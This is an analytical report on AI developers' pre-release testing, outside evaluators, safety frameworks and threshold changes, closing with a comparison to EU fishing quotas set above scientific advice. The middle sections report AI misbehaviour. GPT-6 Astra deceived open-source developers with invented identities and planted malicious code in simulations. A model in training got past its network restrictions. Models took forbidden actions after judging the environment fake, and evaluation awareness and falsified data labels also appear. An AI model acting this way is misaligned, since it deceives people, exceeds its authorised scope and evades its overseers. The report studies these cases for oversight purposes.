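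METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". But METR would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An evaluator assessing a model before its release would not have that evidence.

The same problem appears in METR's review of a separate report, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. The argument relied partly on another survey about how people used the model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample and wording. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought the argument also left out the danger that AI could greatly speed up research long before it automated all of it.

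METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the release, including results from METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field of research. Based only on the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed. It then updated its review to account for changes that Anthropic planned to make, but it did not think that the report adequately supported its conclusion even with those changes.

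### Safeguard flaws

Outside testers also look for ways around a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help with something it should refuse. UK AISI attacked GPT-5's safeguards as part of its tests, according to the Future of Life Institute.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company fixed flaws that internal and external testers found and checked Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. These statements don't specify which flaws AISI found or what happened to each.

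Developers have their own reasons to fix jailbreaks, which can embarrass them and help criminals. Fixing one also usually costs much less than postponing a launch. A good record of fixing safeguard flaws is therefore weak evidence that a developer would follow advice not to release a model.

### UK AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The system card it published that day included AISI's main findings, so OpenAI knew about the problem when it released the model. AISI published its own post warning about the model on 28 September.

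AISI had tested whether Astra would carry out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises after earlier attempts had failed, in a setting where someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. The internet was fake, and other AI models produced the responses to Astra's actions.

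Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked targets on the simulated internet in 60 of 499 runs (12%). It invented identities to deceive the developers of an open-source project, made useful contributions to win their trust, and wrote malicious code for the project. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, this happened in only 2 of 500 runs.

Astra often tried to ask the user for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases it had recognised in its chain of thought that the messages were automated.

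Astra also often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that nothing was real, the results would be much weaker evidence of danger. But AISI pointed out that models from other companies had wrongly called real environments simulated before taking forbidden actions. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a recent failure of this kind, in which AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during a routine test in July. In October, AISI published an investigation into why one of the models involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack.

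AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI defended the release mainly by comparing Astra with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, an automated monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. OpenAI also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use in which Astra can operate tools.

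OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter summary published the same day, describes Astra as better than Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". It does not mention AISI's findings, so someone who read only the summary that day would not have known of any evidence against this improvement. AISI then reported in its September post that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This comparison is absent from the AISI findings in the system card, and it bears directly on OpenAI's main reason for releasing the model. Both results can be true, because a model can improve on ordinary coding tasks and get worse in difficult hacking exercises.

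Astra's bad behaviour had fallen from 55.4% to zero in one of OpenAI's hacking tests, but only by a factor of two or three in more realistic work settings. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this pattern fits training that corrects specific bad behaviours but leaves the underlying problem in place. On 9 September OpenAI added an explanation of how its tests related to Astra's training and a warning that finding no failures in those tests does not prove the model is reliable. It did not withdraw its claim that Astra was better aligned than Sol.

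AISI's published findings contain no advice for or against release. AISI may have advised OpenAI privately, or may have considered the decision OpenAI's to make. No rule required OpenAI to wait, and it released Astra while an outside finding was unresolved and follow-up tests were still running.

### How long evaluators had before release

AISI could not finish its work on Astra before the launch, and evaluators often have little time for testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists the testing times that developers and evaluators have published. Miclchen had an AI model compile the list and then spot-checked it. The table below combines this list with figures from the Future of Life Institute and the Astra system card.

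| Model and release | Evaluator | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Not named | Three to five weeks |
| Grok-4, 2025 | Not named | More than five weeks |
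| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing; access began four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access began seven days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; one week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
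| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days |

The sources mostly agree where they overlap. The Future of Life Institute gives the same starting date for AISI's access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a similar length of time for GPT-5. But miclchen's suggestion that GPT-5 had the longest documented window among recent models conflicts with the institute's figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4. Those two figures come from the companies' own survey answers, and outsiders can't check them because neither company named its evaluators.

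The list covers only tests whose length someone has disclosed, so these tests may not be typical. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported only that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview during a limited period in March 2026.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 working days for testing is appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. Among the tests with a named evaluator, only METR's work on GPT-5 came close to that. Testing time has not increased steadily either, since Apollo had less time with Astra in 2026 than METR had with GPT-4.5 the year before.

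Short tests also produce weaker findings. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in only 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way, because little time was available and, at the highest reasoning setting, Astra stated in about half of the samples that it might be under evaluation. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that designing the necessary experiments would take too long. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, 12 days after Apollo received its first version.

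Even a clear finding is hard to act on if it arrives a few days before launch. The developer has to reproduce the result, find its cause, and change the model or its safeguards. It then has to test again, because the change might not work or might create a new problem. With Claude Opus 4, a missing dataset explained only part of the problem, and Anthropic had to try several fixes.

METR gave OpenAI its preliminary results on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before the release. That may be enough time to add a filter that blocks certain requests, but it is probably not enough to retrain a large model and repeat the outside tests. A developer that receives a serious finding at that stage can postpone the launch, or it can take the much easier option of publishing the finding and releasing the model anyway.

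Testing earlier gives the developer more time to respond, but the model will then change before release. Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 in this way. Evaluators can address this by testing an early version and then repeating the same tests on the version intended for release. OpenAI gave outside evaluators both versions of GPT-5, as it had with o3. But the evaluators finished testing after OpenAI had made the model widely available to its own staff, so a warning against internal use would have come too late.

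### What the public record leaves out

Developers largely decide which evaluators see their models before release. METR lists 15 evaluation reports up to September 2026. It produced 12 of them in partnership with developers, including all those on OpenAI and Anthropic models, and the other three covered models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. METR takes no payment for this work, but it depends on companies for access, which gives it a reason to be cautious about criticising them. However, its criticism of Anthropic in May 2026 shows that access does not always lead to a favourable review.

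In the Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers, three had no mention of external safety testing for the models examined: Meta (Llama 4), DeepSeek (R1) and Alibaba (Qwen3-Max). Google DeepMind reported that outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its own staff rated the severity of any harms and wrote up the results. The public probably would not know which testers to ask whether any of them had urged Google to delay the release.

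Confidentiality agreements also limit what the public learns about evaluators' concerns. The public knows about Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 because Anthropic chose to publish it. Fortune (2025) noted at the time that Google and OpenAI had been criticized for publishing system cards late or not at all. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say over what its system cards contain. During METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic could remove sensitive details and had a general right to veto publication. It did not use the veto, and METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, which would have made a suppressed review easier to notice.

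The public record could overstate or understate how often developers act on evaluators' concerns. Suppose an evaluator privately warns a company about a model and the company postpones the release by two months. If the company never announced a release date, outsiders won't know about the delay, and the successful warning goes uncounted. If the company instead ignores the warning and a confidentiality agreement keeps the evaluator quiet, outsiders see an ordinary launch. There is no way to tell which happens more often.

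Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers an unreleased model called "Model 2". Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), speculates in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company might not have released it because it was a specialised model for internal work, or because Anthropic judged it too capable or too dangerous.

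## Do developers keep to the thresholds they set for themselves?

Outside evaluators seldom warn a developer publicly, but developers apply their own thresholds whenever they release a major model. Whether they keep to those thresholds is also evidence of whether they would follow outside ones. A company sets its own threshold knowing its costs and release plans, so that threshold should be the easiest for it to keep. If the company breaks or loosens it, it will probably resist a stricter one set by someone else. Keeping to it is weaker evidence, because the company may have chosen a level that rarely constrains it. For example, a developer that adds safeguards only at its own 40% threshold can have a perfect record without showing that it would accept an evaluator's 20% threshold.

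Anthropic and OpenAI have both added safeguards when a model reached or might have reached a threshold, and OpenAI has held back one model over a safety problem. The alleged breaches mostly involve missing documents and disputed wording. Developers have departed further from their original limits by rewriting them.

### Scoring promises and conduct

Three assessments have tried to score the companies, but none directly tests whether a company obeyed a capability threshold. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares companies' public conduct with their promises to the US government. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) grades the text of twelve safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers both policy and conduct.

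| Study | Sample | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies, 30 indicators, evidence to the end of 2024 | Mean 53.3%, range 13.3% to 83.3% | Conduct, as far as companies disclosed it |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 safety frameworks, 65 criteria | Median 18%, range 8% to 34% | Written policy |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies, 37 indicators, evidence to 3 June 2026 | 0.33 to 2.66 on a scale that tops out at 4.3 | Policy in some domains, conduct in others |

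Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments included having outsiders attack models to find weaknesses, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased weights. Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each indicator that its own published documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them. The full team settled the rest by discussion.

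OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 points, the most of any company, and Apple earned 4. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies, so the companies most likely to build a dangerous model were also the best at showing that they had kept their word. They did much worse on protecting weights. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on that commitment, and the average was about 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the company scores it reports work out at 17%, the figure in the abstract.)

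A zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work and published nothing about it, so a mean of 53% does not imply that companies broke 47% of their promises. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof, and they have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their model weights. The scoring was also generous in places, with several companies getting full marks for watermarking images and audio because they don't make models that produce either. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether companies acted because of the commitments or would have done the same anyway.

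Stelling and colleagues, most of them from the nonprofit SaferAI, compared the frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, taking each text at face value. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere 8%. A company that copied its rivals' best provision on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not adopting what others already have. SaferAI had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%.

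A low score here means that a company promised little, which makes its promises easy to keep. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" in their passages on pausing development, and an observer could hardly ever prove that a company had failed to consider something.

In the same assessment, all twelve companies scored zero on a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. None scored above 25% on letting outsiders check or influence how they test for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic promised an outside review roughly once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. The frameworks predate the embedded evaluations of late 2026, and METR's right to publish its findings on Anthropic without approval goes well beyond anything in them.

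Seven independent experts graded nine companies from A to F in six domains for the Future of Life Institute's index, using evidence the institute gave them. One domain covers the written frameworks, another covers the tests that companies ran on their main models, and a third covers measured outcomes such as benchmark results and safety incidents. The table below compares these three domains for the five companies that have published frameworks.

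| Company | Written framework | Testing carried out | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | C− | D+ | D− |
| xAI | D | D− | F |

The companies with better frameworks also tend to test more and cause less measured harm. This doesn't show that the frameworks led to more testing or less harm, since a company that takes safety seriously would probably do well on all three. There are only five companies, and the grades depend on how each expert weighted the evidence, so the pattern could also be partly due to chance or to a company's general reputation influencing its reviewers.

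The index's section on whistleblowing comes closest to showing that companies broke their own commitments. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. They were most critical of Meta, which had a reasonable policy on paper but enforced an agreement that stopped at least one former employee from criticising it. Whistleblowing policies are not capability thresholds, but outsiders may depend on them to find out whether a company has crossed a threshold.

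### Thresholds that led to action

Anthropic faced an early test in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, whose early snapshot Apollo had warned about. Anthropic's policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and reserved ASL-3 for models that might substantially help someone with a basic technical background make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could not rule it out as it had for earlier models. It therefore released the model with ASL-3 safeguards, including automated filters for conversations about such weapons and stronger protection of the weights.

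OpenAI took the same approach to cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. In the system card, OpenAI says this was the first launch it treated as High in cybersecurity, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. The company's safeguards, as quoted in Fortune (2026), included automated monitoring and a scheme that limited the advanced capabilities to trusted users. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits to developers working on cyber defence.

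Both companies acted before they were sure, as a cautious reading of a threshold would require. An outside evaluator would have had trouble forcing either decision, because the evidence was ambiguous. But the decisions also cost the companies fairly little, since both still released their models and the safeguards mostly restricted uses that few paying customers need.

The Critical threshold should restrict a company much more, because it requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the company's first steps in August, when it could not yet rule out that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and better encryption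 of the weights. It also planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model's cyber capabilities before release.

According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models close to deployment and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. When OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August, a significant amount of research related to Astra or cybersecurity was still on hold. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

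These steps were expensive for a company competing with its rivals. The threshold probably contributed to them, but it was not the only cause. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and the company was under pressure to tighten its security. OpenAI described the changes as part of a wider move to stricter standards.

It's harder to say whether OpenAI followed its rule exactly. The company paused some work on Astra but allowed work that met the new requirements to continue. That would comply with the rule if OpenAI had already specified its Critical standard, but the August accounts don't show that it had. OpenAI's 2025 framework described safeguards for High in some detail but left the Critical standard for later. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It was still rewriting the framework two weeks before it announced that Astra had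 reached Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version, is the clearest case of a developer making a large sacrifice for safety. OpenAI had planned to release it publicly in October 2026. In late September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

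This shows that OpenAI will give up a planned release when its own staff find a serious enough problem. But the problem was the model's behaviour, and no published account ties the decision to a capability threshold. OpenAI's staff also ran the tests and judged the results. If AISI or METR had reported the same behaviour and OpenAI's own tests had found nothing, the company might have gone ahead with the release, as it did with the first Astra when AISI's findings were unresolved.

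OpenAI had just had another reason for caution. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to get past its network restrictions and gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news site IThome. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It took these steps, like the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, in response to something a model had done.

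Anthropic has also restricted a model, Mythos, because of what it could do. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used operating systems and browsers, and could write working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic released a version with more safeguards, Fable 5, in June 2026. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension under export-control powers, citing national security. This case comes closest to a counterexample because an outside body intervened, but that body was a government department using a trade power, not an evaluator applying a capability threshold.

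### Alleged breaches

The most detailed accusation against a developer came from the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. A few days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the group alleged that the company had failed to apply safeguards that its own framework required. Nolan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

The dispute is about safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI needed these safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex because it had treated the model as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a High model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that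 the framework was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report published with the model.

A table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber capability. The column listing this requirement mentions no condition about autonomy. The neighbouring column, which explains the risks, describes how a model might escape its controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI reads this explanation as a condition on the requirement.

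A second passage could support either side. In a separate table, the response listed for long-range autonomy is to require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High or Critical capabilities. This requirement could apply to every High model, or only to those that also have long-range autonomy.

The critics have the better reading of the main rule, because a reader would look in the column of required safeguards to find out what OpenAI must do. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI could have updated its plan before the release. Even on this reading, OpenAI would have broken the rule only if it had deployed the model internally on a large scale, and the complaint as reported doesn't settle whether it had.

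OpenAI also handled uncertainty differently in its two judgments about GPT-5.3-Codex. It had no definitive proof that the model had reached High in cybersecurity, but applied the threshold as a precaution. It also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, yet concluded from substitute tests and expert judgment that the model lacked this ability. The Midas Project objected that an older, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have applied the extra safeguards under its own reading of the rule.

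California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so OpenAI was in effect also accused of breaking the law. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident that it had complied. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called a violation especially embarrassing because the law lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it at any time.

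OpenAI has since separated its legal compliance document from its fuller policy. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, explains how its practices meet California and EU law, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond those laws. Anthropic had published a similar compliance document in December 2025. Separate documents make it easier for a regulator to see what a company considers itself legally bound to do. They could also let a company argue that it broke only a voluntary promise.

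A company's failure to publish a document is easier to prove than its failure to put safeguards in place. Stelling and colleagues name six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, that had committed at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks and had not done so when the study was written. They also report that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, its version of a system card, after committing to share evaluation results. They record no explanation from xAI. These companies clearly did not do what they had said they would, although publishing a document is much easier than holding back a model.

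Critics have complained about late or missing system cards at Google and OpenAI. Whether these lapses broke the companies' frameworks depends on the frameworks' wording. OpenAI promises to release test results for "major deployments" but doesn't define the term, so it can decide that a smaller release needs no card. Stelling and colleagues read Google DeepMind's framework as containing no commitment to publish evaluation results at all. A late card from Google may therefore fall short of what the company told the White House about public reporting without breaking its framework.

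### Loosening a limit without breaking it

If a model exceeds a company's threshold, the company can add safeguards or change the threshold. In February 2025, for example, xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests. The final framework, published in August, omitted the draft's thresholds. xAI broke no rule, because it had not adopted the draft, and it may have had good reasons to think the thresholds were badly chosen. But someone who read only the final framework would not learn that a released model had exceeded the thresholds xAI first proposed.

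The table compares older and newer wording from four developers.

| Developer | Earlier commitment | Later commitment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A Critical threshold for persuasion "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action" | Persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" |
| xAI, August 2025 | Notify law enforcement "immediately" | "We may notify" |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | AI research accelerating "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | Accelerating "from historical rates" |
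| Anthropic, February 2026 | Not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards | Consider a pause, depending on competitors |

Google DeepMind's change in wording makes the threshold harder for outsiders to check. If AI research sped up to 2.2 times its average pace in 2020 to 2024, an outsider could argue under the old wording that the model responsible had passed the example figure of 2. Under the new wording, Google can choose a later period for comparison, when research was already faster, and can decide how much acceleration counts as substantial. The same model could therefore cross the old threshold but not the new one.

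Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. They acknowledge that a company might simplify its public text while improving its internal practices, or might have learned that an earlier limit was wrong. Without a record of the reasons, outsiders can't easily tell these cases from a company relaxing a limit for its own convenience.

When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it decided to track only capabilities that meet five criteria, including that the harm would be severe and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet these criteria, and that the company could address political manipulation through its usage rules and through work with lawmakers and other companies. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of topics for further research, partly because much of the relevant information is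 classified.

The revision drew criticism at once. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that persuasion partly needs a society-wide response but argued that OpenAI should still track it. His objection is convincing for the old Critical threshold. A model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their interests could plausibly cause harm on the scale OpenAI calls severe, and a ban on political campaigning would do little to prevent that.

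OpenAI's revision also made AI self-improvement a category of its own and added separate reports on whether safeguards work, which the company's Safety Advisory Group reviews before making a recommendation. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic on an online forum found the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and the Critical one extremely high. The Critical threshold was still low enough to matter, since Astra reached it less than a year and a half later.

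Anthropic's change in February 2026 was the most important because its pledge had been the firmest. The previous version of its policy, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 removed the promise to pause unilaterally. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

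Anthropic explained its reasons at length, and Stelling and colleagues cite this as an example of a more transparent way to change a framework. The argument about competition is serious. If the most careful developer stops and the others carry on, dangerous models will still be built, possibly by a less careful company. The Frontier Model Forum has similarly argued that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage when its competitors use weaker safeguards.

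One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause, some of them citing competitors. Its reviewers thought this gave all the companies an incentive to lower their standards together.

Suppose three companies each promise to pause at a dangerous threshold, but only if they are at least six months ahead of the others. If their models are all within two months of one another, none of them has to pause, even after all three have crossed the threshold. Anthropic is right that pausing alone might achieve little, but a pledge with this condition offers almost no protection in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

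Developers' policies included conditions about competitors before the 2026 rewrite. Anthropic's previous policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if Anthropic would add little risk because a rival lacked equivalent safeguards. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophic scenario possible, so it might not apply if a rival had a similar model.

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

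Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 80%. OpenAI could lower its own to 85% and stay within its framework, as long as it met the other conditions. If an independent evaluator had advised at least 95%, both companies would now fall short, but OpenAI would still be following its own rule. OpenAI must stay ahead of the rival, so it could not become the worst in the industry, but the least careful developer would still determine how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards.

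In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that all three made this conditional on companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None promised to pause first, or specified what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it could end.

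OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models are approaching or crossing thresholds it first outlined in 2023. Free Press Journal reports that the company is also strengthening its monitoring and applying tougher safeguards in the later stages of training. The new version could therefore be stricter. But it could also redefine Critical so that a model as capable as Astra no longer reaches that threshold, which would let OpenAI develop such a model under lighter rules while still complying with the framework.

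## How far do adopted limits depart from scientific advice in other fields?

In other fields, experts have been recommending limits for decades, so there is much more evidence on how decision-makers treat outside advice. European fishing has one of the most detailed records. Each year the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, recommends a maximum catch in tonnes for each fish stock in the north-east Atlantic. Governments then set the legal limit for that year, called the total allowable catch. Both numbers are public, so they can be compared. Between 2001 and 2019, the EU set its limit above the scientific advice in about six cases out of ten, although the size of the excess fell a great deal.

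### From the advice to the catch

ICES advises the EU and national governments, including those of the UK, Norway and Iceland, at their request. A working group of scientists assesses a stock from catch records and surveys at sea, a second group drafts the advice, and ICES's Advisory Committee adopts it. For stocks with good data, ICES recommends a catch consistent with maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch a stock can support year after year. For stocks with too little data, it applies simpler precautionary rules.

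The European Commission consults councils of industry and environmental groups, then turns the advice into a proposal. It also negotiates with non-EU countries that fish the same stocks. Fisheries ministers from the member states then decide by qualified majority after about three days of private talks. Since Brexit, the EU and the UK have negotiated catch limits for nearly two thirds of the stocks that ministers used to decide on at their December meeting, according to *Taking stock 2024*, a report by the environmental law charity ClientEarth.

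Limits can rise above the advice at more than one of these steps. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Analysis of Fisheries Council agreement on fishing opportunities in the north-east Atlantic* (2019) found that 25 of the Commission's 77 proposed limits for 2019 (32%) exceeded the advice, as did 45 of the 110 limits that ministers adopted (41%). Ministers may not be responsible for the whole difference, because the Commission had not published proposals for the other 33 limits when Pew made its comparison. Some of those limits depended on unfinished talks with other countries.

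Ministers overruled the Commission more directly on the Baltic limits for 2027. The Commission proposed cutting the bycatch limits, which cover fish caught unintentionally while fishing for something else, for three depleted stocks. The cuts would have been 88% for western cod, 51% for eastern cod and 45% for western herring, according to 24Kurier's *Państwa UE uzgodniły kwoty połowowe na Bałtyku na 2027 r*, a Polish news report. Ministers kept all three limits at their 2026 levels of 266, 430 and 788 tonnes, respectively. The Commission's proposal would have reduced the western cod limit to about 32 tonnes.

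Ministers also raised the limit for central Baltic herring by 71%, more than the 49% the Commission had proposed. But The Brussels Times' *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict* reports that the higher figure was still below the scientific advice. Ministers can therefore exceed the Commission's proposal without exceeding the scientific advice.

Catches can exceed scientific advice even when the adopted limit matches it. Since 2019, EU boats have had to land almost everything they catch, and ministers set limits on the assumption that they do, but ClientEarth reports poor compliance. If ICES advises 1,000 tonnes, ministers adopt that limit, and crews land 1,000 tonnes but throw another 200 overboard unreported, the official records show full compliance even though the boats have caught 20% more fish than ICES advised.

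### Calculating the excess

Researchers usually express the gap between limit and advice as a percentage of the advice:

excess = (adopted limit − scientific advice) / scientific advice

North-east Atlantic mackerel is a recent example. In ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025), the scientists advised a catch of no more than 174,357 tonnes in 2026. In December 2025 the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands adopted a total of 299,010 tonnes, as the text of their agreement in the Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks* (2025) confirms. The excess is:

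(299,010 − 174,357) / 174,357 = 0.715

The adopted limit was therefore 71.5% above the advice. This is much larger than the usual excess for a European stock.

The formula doesn't work if ICES advises catching nothing, because it would divide by zero. Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues (2016), in *Landing the blame*, avoided this by adding up the excess tonnage for all stocks and dividing it by the total advised tonnage. For example, if one stock has advice of 100,000 tonnes and a limit of 105,000, and another has advice of zero and a limit of 1,000, the combined excess is 6,000 tonnes, or 6% of the total advised tonnage. Earlier studies had recorded any limit above zero-catch advice as a 100% excess.

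### Two decades of quotas

Carpenter and colleagues collected about 3,000 EU decisions on catch limits for 47 species from 2001 to 2015 and could compare roughly half of them with ICES advice. About seven in ten of those limits exceeded the advice. The average excess was 20%, or 471,490 tonnes a year. They counted a limit below the advice as zero excess, so a low limit for one stock did not offset a high limit for another.

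The excess fell from 33% in 2001 to 7% in 2015, but the share of limits that ministers set above the advice hardly changed. Six species, including mackerel, herring and cod, made up about 80% of the excess tonnage.

Limits departed further from scientific advice when the advice required larger cuts. Spain and Portugal would have had to cut their quotas by an average of 23% and 24% a year to follow it, the most of any country, and their limits exceeded the advice by 37%. Finland could have raised its quotas by 2%, and its limits exceeded the advice by only 10%. Across 15 countries, the size of the advised change statistically explained about half of the variation in how far limits exceeded the advice. Causation may partly run in both directions, since a country that overfishes one year will probably be advised to make a deeper cut the next. An earlier study cited by Carpenter and colleagues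 found a similar pattern for 1984 to 1992, when decision-makers followed the advice well only if it required small changes.

The lead researcher worked for the New Economics Foundation, a think tank that campaigns for better fisheries management, but the paper was peer-reviewed and used public data. A bigger weakness is that quota areas often don't match the areas that ICES assesses. The researchers asked the Commission how it converts one to the other but got no answer, so they made their own assumptions.

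Carpenter's *Uncovering the EU member states most responsible for setting fishing quotas* later extended the series to 2019. About six in ten limits over the whole period were above the scientific advice. Unlike in the earlier paper, the share fell, from eight in ten to five in ten, and the excess dropped from 39% to 10%. The 39% starting figure is higher than the 33% in the earlier paper, so the two series can't simply be joined.

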